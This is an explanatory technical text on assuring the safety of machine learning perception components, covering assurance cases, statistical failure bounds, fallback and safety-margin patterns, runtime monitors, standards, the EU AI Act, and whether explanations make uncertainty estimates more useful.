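Whether a failure probability of at most 1% is low enough depends on what the car does with the network's answer and what a mistake can cause. Safety engineers set out their reasoning on such questions in an assurance case, a structured document that uses arguments and assumptions to connect evidence to a top-level claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe at stop signs". According to *Safety in AI systems* by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, experts generally consider assurance cases suitable when they have little experience with a technology in safety-critical use.

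Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, divide the argument for a machine learning component into two branches. In the first, developers argue that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the second, they argue that the failure probability is below a fixed target, using a safeguarded estimate as evidence. A team needs both branches because it could do everything practicable and still have a network that is too unreliable, or meet an easy target without making an improvement that would have taken little effort.

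Existing safety standards set probabilistic targets for whole safety functions but not for software, because software in the same state always returns the same output for the same input. Kläs and colleagues point out that some faults will still remain in a network, and engineers can estimate how often inputs that trigger them will occur on the road.

### From a hazard rate to a limit on the network

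Kläs and colleagues use the example of a car that has to stop at stop signs. The safety-related failure is that the network misses a stop sign and the component gives no warning that it might be wrong; false detections do not count. They set the target for this failure at 0.2% of stop signs, at a confidence level of 99.99%, and assume that a conventional safety analysis has supplied such a target. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also emphasises deriving component requirements from system-level targets.

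The following figures are invented, but they show how such an analysis might arrive at 0.2%. Suppose society tolerates one event per million hours of driving in which the car runs a stop sign while another vehicle is on a collision course. The car meets one stop sign per hour, and another vehicle is on a collision course at 5% of them. A digital map provides a second source of information, but it lacks 1% of stop signs. If $p$ is the probability that the network misses a sign without a warning, then

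$$1 \times p \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \le 10^{-6}, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 0.002$$

The tolerable rate comes from a decision about acceptable risk, for which Kläs and colleagues mention two common criteria. Under minimum endogenous mortality, a new technology must not add noticeably to existing death rates. A positive risk balance compares the technology's risk with the risk people face today, such as the risk of crashes caused by human drivers.

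The multiplication is correct only if the network is as reliable on signs missing from the map as on all others. New signs at roadworks may be missing from the map and also look unusual. If the network misses 5% of those, the hazard rate is 25 times the tolerable rate, even if the network meets its 0.2% target overall.

To check the target, engineers test the network on images of stop signs. With 100,000 independent images, Kläs and colleagues calculate that it must miss fewer than 149 signs, an observed rate of just under 0.15%. They then allow for the car leaving the target application scope, for example by crossing into France. If experts put the probability of this at 0.05% and the network always fails outside the scope, the bound from the test may be at most

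$$\frac{0.002 - 0.0005}{1 - 0.0005} \approx 0.0015$$

The network can then miss only about 106 of the 100,000 signs. The experts' estimate uses up a quarter of the permitted failure probability. Kläs and colleagues also include wrong labels in their argument. At a target of 0.2%, a label error rate of 0.1% matters, especially if the labellers tend to overlook the same signs as the network.

### What the confidence level adds to the risk

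The target has two parts, 0.2% and 99.99%, and the remaining 0.01% is also a risk. Let $U$ be the bound that engineers compute from a randomly drawn calibration set, and $p$ the true failure probability. With a probability of at least $CL$, $p$ is no higher than $U$. Otherwise the bound is too low, and in the worst case the network always fails. Averaged over calibration sets, this gives

$$p \le E[U] + (1 - CL)$$

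An expected bound of 0.69% at 99.9% confidence therefore supports a claim of about 0.79%. Strictly, 0.69% is the lowest bound that 1,000 images can give, so the expected bound is slightly higher for any network that sometimes fails. For the stop signs, the sum is 0.21%, and the confidence level makes little difference.

A higher confidence level does not always help, because it also raises the bound:

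| Confidence level | Bound, 1,000 error-free images | Bound plus (1 − CL) | Bound, 1,000,000 error-free images | Bound plus (1 − CL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.46% | 1.46% | 0.0005% | 1.0005% |
| 99.9% | 0.69% | 0.79% | 0.0007% | 0.1007% |
| 99.99% | 0.92% | 0.93% | 0.0009% | 0.0109% |
| 99.9999% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.0014% | 0.0015% |

The sum is lowest when the error level is about one divided by the number of images. For 1,000 images, that is a confidence level of 99.9%, and raising it to 99.9999% would weaken the claim. For a million images, the best level is about 99.9999%, and stopping at 99.9% would waste nearly all of the data.

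The worst case in this sum is crude, since a network that always fails could never read 1,000 images correctly. Suppose engineers install a network only if it makes no mistakes on the 1,000 images. The probability that it passes this test and then misreads the next image is

$$p(1-p)^{1000},$$

which is at most 0.037% for any $p$. This is much lower than 0.79%, but it describes the whole procedure, including the networks that never reach the road. The failure rate among networks that pass also depends on how many bad ones the engineers submit.

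### Targets far below one in a thousand

If a safety analysis allows at most one failure in a million cases, a bound at 99.9% confidence cannot meet this target in the sum above, however many images engineers collect, because the 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong is already a thousand times the target. Bringing the whole sum down to one in a million would take about 18 million independent images without an error, while bringing down only the bound, at 99.9% confidence, would take 6.9 million.

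Redundancy can close part of this gap. Two independent components that each fail in 0.1% of cases fail together in one case in a million. But if one in ten failures of the first component coincides with a failure of the second, they fail together in one case in 10,000. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate by counting joint failures would again require millions of images. Engineers therefore have to argue from what causes each component to fail. For example, fog can hide a stop sign from two cameras at once, but it doesn't affect a map that records the sign's location.

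They can also limit exposure, which starts with choosing the right unit to count. A camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 per hour. If any misread image could cause an accident, a hazard rate of one per million hours would allow only about 3 failures in 100 billion images. If the car instead makes one decision per stop sign and meets one sign per hour, the limit is one failure in a million decisions. Restricting the network to certain roads or low speeds helps further, but using it half as often only doubles the permitted failure probability, so exposure limits alone will rarely make up a factor of a thousand.

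A probability distribution fitted to a moderate amount of data can be too inaccurate in its tail to estimate how often rare failures occur. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) tested common models of this kind on German motorway traffic filmed by drones. At thresholds of one in 100 million and below, the models did not capture how people drive.

### Rejecting an output or handing over

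A high uncertainty estimate improves safety only if the system responds to it. The simplest response is to reject the output and leave the decision to someone else. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory where a network inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a person. The requirement might be that fewer than one in 10,000 products leaves the factory with a defect.

A moving car cannot wait for an inspector, but it can hand over to a simpler controller, such as one that follows the speed limits on a map. If the car accepts the network's answer in a share $a$ of cases, with a failure probability of at most $u$, and the fallback fails with probability $f$, then

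$$P(\text{failure}) \le a\,u + (1-a)\,f$$

The small tree described earlier has 1,000 calibration images in dry daylight, 600 in dry darkness and 300 in rain. If the car accepts only estimates below 1%, it uses the network only in dry daylight, which is about 53% of cases, with a bound of 0.69%. If the fallback map is wrong in 2% of the remaining cases, the bound on the overall error rate is about 1.3%, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the map. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the map works in darkness and rain, where the car doesn't use the network.

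### Widening a safety margin

A less drastic response is to keep using the network but act more cautiously. *Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints* (Kläs, Adler and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to handle a model's uncertainty in operation. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares four patterns in a simulation of one commercial vehicle following another.

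The follower must keep enough distance to stop if the leader brakes hard. For the follower's speed $v_F$, reaction time $\rho$, acceleration $a_F$ and braking deceleration $b_F$, and the leader's speed $v_L$ and deceleration $b_L$, the safe distance is

$$d = v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_F\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + \rho\, a_F)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}$$

The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance if it is still accelerating when the leader brakes. The last term is the leader's braking distance. The better the leader's tyres grip the road, the sooner it stops and the more distance the follower needs. Underestimating the leader's friction coefficient is therefore the dangerous error. Without a network, engineers would always assume the highest possible value, 1.1 in this simulation.

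An uncertainty supervisor receives one friction value and the probability that it is too low. If this probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the value with 1.1. A safety margin selector instead receives the probability for every possible friction value and picks the lowest value that meets the threshold. For example, if the estimate is 0.80, the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the threshold is one in a million, the selector adds 4.75 standard deviations and uses 0.94. At 70 km/h, the leader then needs at least 20.4 metres to stop, compared with 17.5 metres at a friction value of 1.1, so the follower can drive 2.9 metres closer.

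Both patterns have an adaptive version in which the threshold depends on the situation. In the simulation, it was one in 100,000 when a driver supervised the system and one in a million otherwise. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average safe distances were:

| Method | Average safe distance |
|---|---|
| Always assume the highest friction | 14.67 m |
| One uncertainty estimate for all situations | 13.73 m |
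| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m |

The selector did better because it fits the margin to each situation, while the supervisor can only accept or discard a value. The best pattern reduced the distance by 4.3 metres, or 29%. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, it saved the same 4.3 metres, but the distance was longer, so the reduction was only 13%. Adapting the threshold saved only about 0.3 metres, since a tenfold change in the threshold moves the margin by half a standard deviation. The patterns also need an accurate network. With a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the required margin exceeds 1.1, and the follower gains nothing.

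These savings are optimistic. The reported distances imply that the follower always brakes at about 6.4 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of about 0.65. The simulation uses 0.41 for snow, where a real follower would need far more distance. Groß and colleagues also assumed that the network's errors follow a normal distribution down to probabilities of one in a million. Bounding such rare errors by counting failures would require millions of test cases.

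If several uncertain quantities enter the formula, engineers can divide the permitted uncertainty among them, but some will use less than their share while others exceed theirs. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and setting one margin for the resulting distance. They leave open how to treat estimates that depend on each other, over time or between networks.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) treats the patterns as different ways of overriding a doubtful value with a safe one. This works only if a safe value exists. A car can usually slow down, but an aircraft can't stop in the air.

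### Rejecting suspect outputs with SPROUT

In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) built SPROUT, a wrapper that accepts or rejects each output of a classifier. They defined nine uncertainty measures, and each version of SPROUT uses a selection of them. Some measures use the classifier's own probabilities, some compare its answer with those of other classifiers, and one measures how unusual the input is. A second classifier combines the results to decide whether to accept the output. Khokhar and colleagues trained this second classifier on other datasets so that users can apply it to a new task without retraining it.

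SPROUT performed best with a simple classifier for detecting network attacks. The classifier was wrong on 22.63% of its inputs, and SPROUT rejected 22.64%, including every error, so it rejected almost no correct answers. On photographs of food, it reduced the errors of an image network from 16.7% of all inputs to 3.3%. On flowers and facial expressions, it helped only a little. SPROUT also made classification four to five times slower. For images, the most important measure by far was agreement with other networks, which makes this version similar to a deep ensemble.

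Khokhar and colleagues report observed error rates but no statistical bound. One of their measures has a setting they call a confidence level, but it only determines how many standard deviations from the average still count as normal.

Engineers could add a bound by running SPROUT on fresh labelled data and counting the errors it accepts. For the network attacks, a 30% test set would contain about 61,500 cases. If these were independent and SPROUT accepted no errors, the probability of an accepted error would be at most 0.011% at 99.9% confidence. That figure is too low for two reasons: recorded network traffic contains many similar cases from the same attack, and this was the best result among many combinations of classifier and dataset.

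### Warnings in a driving simulator

The driving tests in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* also show how early an uncertainty score can warn that a car will leave the road. A network steered a simulated car at up to 30 miles per hour. The researchers caused 265 failures by changing the weather or the light, or by using badly trained networks. An alarm sounded when the score exceeded a threshold set in normal sunny driving. The averages over three sets of tests were:

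| Monitor | Failures flagged 1 second before | Failures flagged 3 seconds before | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 100% | 84% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |

SelfOracle measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image areas the steering network responds to. The three-second column matters more than the one-second column because earlier work in this simulator found that three seconds was enough to prevent a failure at this speed. The best ensembles still missed about one in six failures three seconds ahead. In moderately bad weather, the ensemble of 50 missed 30%.

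Even if a monitor flagged all 265 failures and these were independent, we could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that its probability of missing any given failure is at most 2.6%. But the failures aren't independent, since many happened on the same tracks, and the researchers chose the best settings using the same tests. The false alarms come from only one normal drive per set of tests, so the share of alarms that are correct is also uncertain. Still, the results support using such scores to trigger a fallback, provided that nobody treats them as failure probabilities.

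### What standards and laws require

No widely used safety standard yet calls for attaching a Clopper-Pearson bound to a neural network. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets target failure rates for safety functions, and Kläs and colleagues propose applying such a target to a network. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, prohibits manufacturers from dividing driving situations so finely that each one appears to need less protection. This affects the adaptive patterns, because a designer can't justify a lenient threshold by inventing a narrow category such as "wet roads on weekday mornings".

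ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument and covers measures during operation, but it leaves the target failure probability to the manufacturer's safety analysis. ISO/IEC TS 25223, still a draft in 2025, is about uncertainty quantification in AI systems. It will be a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects not yet ready for a full standard.

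Khokhar and colleagues quote a guideline, ISO/IEC TR 24028, under which machine learning software "must incorporate diagnostic measures". However, that document is a technical report, so it can inform engineers but not impose requirements on them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. For a camera, these could be the conditions engineers use as quality factors, such as rain and darkness. Neither article requires an uncertainty estimate for each output or a confidence level.

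These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act does not apply Articles 13 and 15 directly to cars. It only obliges the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes rules for approving vehicles.

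In 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, Sicking and colleagues expected regulators to ask for evidence that a machine learning system is technically appropriate, and they designed their framework for testing uncertainty estimates to provide it. A safeguarded estimate could well be part of such evidence. But a provider may satisfy the Act's wording on accuracy by declaring an average accuracy of 97% and listing the conditions that reduce it, without bounding the failure probability of a single output.

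## Do explanations make an uncertainty estimate more useful for safety?

Suppose two cameras each read a sign as "limit 30", with an upper bound of 19% on the probability that the reading is wrong. One bound comes from a decision-tree leaf for images taken in rain, the other from a bin of images with similar confidence scores. If engineers counted the failures properly, both bounds are equally sound. The developers of the uncertainty wrapper still count readability among its advantages, because an engineer can see that the leaf's bound is related to rain. Whether this explanation helps safety depends on whether it is correct and what people can do with it.

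### Built-in reasons and added ones

In an uncertainty wrapper, the explanation is part of the calculation. The path through the decision tree determines which failures engineers count, so it also shows why the estimate was high. Other methods start from an opaque score, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and add an explanation later.

CLUE, from *Getting a CLUE* by Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), searches for a similar, realistic input about which the network would be more certain. For a sign photographed against the sun, this might be the same sign without the glare. Comparing the two images shows what made the network uncertain.

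Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a score among the inputs. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) applied them to uncertainty in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are known, and there are $n$ inputs in total, input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

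which is its average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could become known. Suppose the uncertainty is 4% when neither weather nor light is known, 12% when only rain is known, 6% when only darkness is known and 20% when both are. Rain adds 8 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after darkness, so its Shapley value is 11 points. Darkness gets 5, and together they account for the rise from 4% to 20%.

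Calibrated Explanations gives a probability interval instead of a single number. It fits a non-decreasing function to the calibration data twice, adding the new case once with each of two possible labels. If the fits give 0.70 and 0.90 for the probability that a reading is correct, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{0.90}{1 - 0.70 + 0.90} = 0.75$$

The method then changes one input at a time and recalculates the interval. Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, extended the method with "ensured explanations", which identify changes that would narrow the interval. For example, the interval for the same sign might be 0.84 to 0.90 in daylight.

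An output with a narrow probability interval can still be unreliable. If the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51, the output would be wrong about half the time. Löfström and colleagues therefore rank explanations by both probability and interval width. In theory, one end of the interval is calibrated, but nobody can tell which end until the true label is known. This guarantee differs from an upper bound at 99.9% confidence.

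Heat maps can show where in an image the uncertainty arises. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, use a network that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The share of missing evidence is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}$$

With three possible signs and no evidence, $u$ is 100%. With 18 units of evidence for "limit 30", it falls to 14%. Nine units each for "limit 30" and "limit 80" also give 14%, even though the evidence conflicts. Jeong and colleagues draw one map for missing evidence and another for conflicting evidence, so an engineer could distinguish a sign hidden by snow from one with a smudged digit. However, the network itself produces the amounts of evidence, which are not based on counted failures.

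A separate line of research is about how far people can trust an explanation. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review of this work, gives the example of a network that correctly named the species of a wild bee in a photograph. Hiding more and more random pixels gave 150 versions of the photograph, and three common explanation methods each drew a heat map of the important areas for every version. Each method's maps varied widely, which is a reason to distrust them but does not give the probability that the network named the wrong species.

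### Explaining a badly calibrated score

Many added explanations depend on what the network does when part of its input is missing. To find out how important the digits on a sign are, a program hides them and measures how much the score falls. Shapley values use this approach, as does LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) showed that networks are often badly calibrated on such incomplete inputs.

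They measured the importance of a group of inputs by how much the network's average penalty falls when these inputs are visible, compared with hiding everything. They proved that this improvement has three parts:

$$\text{improvement} = \text{baseline bias} + \text{information about the label} - \text{calibration error}$$

The baseline bias is the error in the scores when all inputs are hidden. The middle term measures how much information the network's output, based only on the visible inputs, gives about the true label. The calibration error is subtracted from this term, so inputs that the network uses well can look unimportant because its scores are too high or too low when the other inputs are hidden.

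Temperature scaling on complete images may not improve calibration on partly hidden ones. For a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, the largest calibration error on partly hidden images was 0.262, and ordinary temperature scaling raised it to 0.306. (These figures use a measure from information theory, so they are not percentage points.) Decker and colleagues then fitted a separate temperature for each level of hiding, which reduced the error to 0.008. This correction also improved the explanations. On an electricity dataset, the researchers removed the three inputs that the explanations ranked highest and retrained the network. Its penalty rose by 33% with the corrected ranking and 24% with the original one, so the corrected ranking was better at finding the inputs that matter.

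Their theorem about individual explanations is much less useful. It limits the average squared error of an explanation to

$$2\,\text{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $\text{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all ways of hiding inputs. At 95%, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4 anyway. The evidence that calibration improves individual explanations therefore comes from the experiments, in which the corrected explanations changed less when the image changed slightly.

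Decker and colleagues explained class scores, but Shapley values for an uncertainty score probably have the same problem, because they also require hiding inputs. Reading a path through a wrapper's decision tree avoids this problem because it doesn't hide any inputs.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to decide which explanation to show, if any. If the model has seen too little similar data (high epistemic uncertainty), the user sees a notice that the model lacks training for this case instead of the usual explanation. If the data are ambiguous (high aleatoric uncertainty), the user sees a counterfactual, which here is the most similar training example with a different label. Otherwise, the user sees a list of the most important inputs.

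These rules were tested on ten tabular datasets. When ambiguity was measured from neighbouring examples, counterfactuals were closer where ambiguity was higher, with rank correlations between ambiguity and distance of −0.45 to −0.89. This partly follows from the definitions, because the measure is high when neighbours have different labels, and the counterfactual is the nearest neighbour with a different label. When ambiguity was measured with a random forest, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

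The rule for withholding explanations seems more useful for safety. In a test on handwritten digits, the image with the highest epistemic uncertainty received a counterfactual that made no sense, and a user is better off without it. Zhu and colleagues measured how stable and close the explanations were, but not whether anyone made better decisions with them.

### What a readable leaf is good for

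A wrapper's built-in reason describes the same images whose failures engineers counted, which an added explanation usually doesn't do. Suppose a bin of similar scores contains 200 images with rain and 10 failures, and 100 images with glare and 26 failures. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bound on the bin's failure rate is 19%. An added explanation might correctly attribute a new image's score to glare, but the 19% bound is for the rain and glare images together, and the network misread 26% of the images with glare. To get a bound for glare, engineers would have to count those failures separately, as they do for each leaf of a tree.

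People who know the roads but have no training in machine learning can check the list of factors. They might notice that none of the nine factors chosen by Groß and colleagues describes stickers or overhanging branches. They can also compare the tree's leaves with outside records. In the small tree described earlier, 300 of the 1,900 calibration images (16%) showed rain. If weather records show rain during 25% of driving time, the calibration set does not represent the target application scope, and an assessor can find this out before any car is on the road. Engineers can compare score bins in a similar way, but only after running the network on images from the intended conditions.

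An explanation also helps people choose a countermeasure. A steamed-up lens needs a heater, a dirty lens needs a washer, and a dirty sign needs to be reported to the road authority. If the car has only an opaque score, it can slow down or ignore the reading, but nobody learns what to fix.

Readable leaves also match the way manufacturers describe operating conditions. A manufacturer could approve the camera for dry daylight only and quote that leaf's bound of 0.69%. Score bins don't allow a comparable rule, because a driver cannot decide in advance to avoid signs that will get a low confidence score.

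### Reasons that are plausible but wrong

Explanations do not make the bound itself more reliable, because the calculation uses only the counts of images and failures. If a car only has to brake when the bound exceeds 5%, an explanation does not make it brake any sooner.

The reason can also mislead, because a path through the tree shows how the wrapper arrived at its estimate but not why the network failed. Suppose most of the dark images in a calibration set came from cars with an older lens, and the lens caused most of the errors. The tree splits on darkness because darkness separates failures from correct readings, and the bound for the dark leaf is valid for this mixture of cars. But an engineer who takes darkness to be the cause might fit brighter headlights, which would change little, and cars with a new lens would still get an uncertainty estimate that is far too high in the dark.

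*Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example of a hidden cause, in which a skin lesion model was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in the training photographs of malignant lesions. Experts listing quality factors for this model would probably think of lighting, focus and lesion size before rulers. If doctors tend to measure large lesions, a decision tree might split on size instead, which would look medically sensible.

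*Uncertainty in XAI* warns against judging explanations by how plausible they are. An odd explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and a plausible one may not match what the model does. In a safety review, a sensible-looking tree may lead assessors to stop searching for further causes, whereas an opaque score at least makes it obvious that nobody has found them.

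Engineers can test whether a factor is a cause by changing it and nothing else. Groß and colleagues could do this easily because they added rain, darkness and other defects to existing photographs. If the network reads a sign correctly but misreads it after they darken the image, darkness caused the error, at least for edited photographs. A tree fitted to ordinary road data cannot separate causes from coincidences this way.

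### What a single tree costs

A short list of factors and a single path may also separate easy images from difficult ones less well than a more complicated method. Gerber and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study of pedestrian detection. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they drove a car through a town while pedestrians crossed the road up to 25 metres away. They detected the pedestrians with YOLOv3, a widely used detection network. A detection counted as correct if its box and the true box shared at least 25% of their combined area.

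The training data contained 1.2 million cases with evenly varied weather. The calibration and test sets each had about 400,000 cases, with weather drawn from ten years of German records. These two sets were meant to share no simulated sequences. The leaves were calibrated at a confidence level of 99.99%.

Gerber and colleagues compared the usual single tree with the five softer alternatives mentioned earlier. A random forest averages the estimates of many trees, each grown on a random selection of the data. Soft trees, like fuzzy trees, weight several branches, and the last two methods average several fuzzy or soft trees. Unspecificity is the variance minus the resolution. Lower values are better in every column.

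| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.12176 | 0.12109 | 0.00066 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.11908 | 0.00646 | 0.11261 | 0.05918 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.13568 | 0.01252 | 0.12316 | 0.07617 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.13799 | 0.00407 | 0.13393 | 0.08611 |
| Soft tree | 0.16239 | 0.00001 | 0.16238 | 0.10664 |
| Bagged soft trees | 0.16279 | 0.00001 | 0.16277 | 0.10751 |

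The random forest had the best Brier score, about 2% lower than the single tree's, but it appeared badly overconfident, like the other alternatives. Gerber and colleagues concluded that softening the thresholds is a trade-off and that the forest's unreliability makes it less attractive in many cases.

The soft tree's results cast doubt on this comparison. Taken literally, its unspecificity of 0.00001 means that it separated failures from correct detections almost perfectly, yet its Brier score was the second worst of the six. Its unreliability almost equals its Brier score, which happens when nearly every case has its own estimate and so forms its own group. That would explain the figures, but Gerber and colleagues do not state how they grouped the estimates.

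A calculation shows how large the effect could be. The variance in the study was 0.203, which corresponds to a failure rate of 28% (or 72%, which seems unlikely). If a model gave perfectly calibrated estimates of about 5% for 60% of the cases and about 63% for the rest, with tiny differences so that no value repeated, the decomposition without grouping would give them an unreliability of 0.122, of which 0.062 would count as overconfidence. The random forest's figures were similar, at 0.113 and 0.059, so its reported overconfidence is no evidence that it understated the risk.

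The forest may still have done so, but only a fair test would show whether it did. Engineers could sort the 400,000 test cases by the forest's estimate, divide them into 100 bins of about 4,000 and compare each bin's average estimate with its failure rate.

Brier scores do not depend on how the cases are grouped, so the soft trees were indeed about a third worse than the single tree, though it is unclear from the figures whether poor separation or poor calibration was the cause. The forest also separated the cases at least slightly better than the single tree, because its true unspecificity cannot exceed its Brier score of 0.1191, which is already below the single tree's 0.1211. Readability therefore reduced resolution, perhaps by as little as one percentage point of the variance, but by more if part of the forest's Brier score came from real miscalibration.

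Binning and bounding the forest's estimates would give it the same kind of guarantee as the tree, so the tree's remaining advantage would be that it is easier to read. A reader has to follow only one path in a single tree, but one path in every tree of a forest. Gerber and colleagues rated the single tree as the easiest to interpret and the others as acceptable, based on their own judgment rather than a test with readers.

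### One warning with three possible causes

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* illustrates how experts could use uncertainty estimates in a laboratory. In flow cytometry, blood cells pass a laser one at a time, and sensors record how strongly each cell shows certain markers. Specialists then identify the cell types by drawing boundaries on plots of these markers. The study used small neural networks to identify the cell types in blood from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 recorded events per donor. It used samples from 33 donors for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing.

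The researchers derived some of their new quality factors from the plots, including how densely other events surround a cell and how many events in the same cluster received the same label. Both make sense to someone who works with such plots. For natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, combining these factors with the marker values lowered the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. The leaves accounted for 43% of the variation in whether the network was right, compared with about a tenth for the basic traffic sign wrapper. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that factors specific to the field can be worth the effort.

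The estimates have two uses in the study. One is to give a range for the number of cells of each type. The lower limit assumes that some of the cells the network counted do not belong to the type, and the upper limit that it overlooked others. Suppose the network labels 20,000 of 65,000 events as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 1% each, and the other 45,000 have an uncertainty of 0.4%. The range is then

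$$20{,}000 - 200 = 19{,}800 \quad \text{to} \quad 20{,}000 + 180 = 20{,}180,$$

or 30.5% to 31.0% of all events. In the test samples, the ranges tended to be wider where the network had visibly miscounted, so a wide range could tell a specialist which samples to check.

The other use is to colour each event in the plot by its uncertainty. Three samples with high uncertainty for natural killer cells called for different actions:

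- In sample 26, the network was right and the boundary drawn by hand was inaccurate. A specialist could accept the network's result.
- In sample 28, two groups of cells overlapped, and the chosen markers could not separate them. Drawing the boundary again would not help, so the laboratory would need different markers or a new blood sample.
- In sample 18, the network was wrong. Sorting the cells by hand would correct the result.

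A single number for each sample could not have distinguished these cases, so they are good evidence that the location of the uncertainty matters. They are weaker evidence that a readable tree helps, because a specialist would recognise the cause from the coloured plot without following any path through the tree, and an ensemble's opaque score could be used to colour the same plot. The researchers also knew where the hand-drawn boundaries lay, which a laboratory would not normally know for a new sample. No trial involved clinicians, and all donors were healthy.

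Sample 18 also shows a limit of the guarantee. The wrapper marked only some of the network's errors, and the range was too narrow. The researchers suspect this happened because events from the same donor are dependent. If a donor's events were either all right or all wrong, 33 error-free calibration samples would support an upper bound on the error rate no lower than 13% at the study's 99% confidence level, even if they contained millions of events.

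### Experiments with people

Salvi and colleagues report that clinicians can find uncertainty measures hard to interpret and use, and that most methods do not explain where the uncertainty comes from. Löfström and colleagues cite a study in which users ranked a prediction's uncertainty as more important than the prediction itself. This suggests that people want the information, but it doesn't show that they use it well.

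Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants guessed, with a model's help, whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the model's confidence were better at relying on the model when it was likely to be right. Explaining how each input contributed to the model's prediction did not have this effect. Even the confidence figures did not make the final decisions more accurate, perhaps because the participants knew little that the model did not.

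Results for explanations in general are mixed. *Uncertainty in XAI*, a review, lists experiments in which explanations helped people with tasks such as detecting hate speech, predicting students' grades and choosing insulin doses for virtual patients. In other experiments, people did worse with explanations, which researchers often attribute to the extra mental effort. There is also evidence that explanations can make people follow a model even when it is wrong. The review notes a lack of studies on how people respond when they are also told how uncertain an explanation is.

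The most important question for safety assurance is whether explanations help people find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied this with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. All participants saw apartment price predictions from equivalent models, but only some could see how the model calculated them. Participants who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. This is evidence against assuming that people will catch a model's errors if they can see how it works.

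In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to rely on a planted cue, like the ruler in the skin photographs. The post hoc explanations they tested did not reliably reveal the cue unless the user already knew what to look for. The explanations worked especially badly for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to a cue that the network did not use.

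The results for CLUE are more encouraging. Antorán and colleagues asked people to predict whether a model would be certain or uncertain about new cases, and CLUE's explanations helped them do this better than the alternatives did. However, this task is easier than recognizing when an uncertainty estimate is wrong.

None of these experiments asked safety assessors to review a bounded estimate with a hidden fault. A direct test would give one group of assessors a wrapper's tree and another group opaque bins with the same bounds. The fault could be a calibration set that contains too little data from rainy conditions, or a tree that lacks a factor for stickers. If 60% of assessors found the fault with the tree and 40% without it, the experiment would need about 100 assessors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which could make recruitment difficult.
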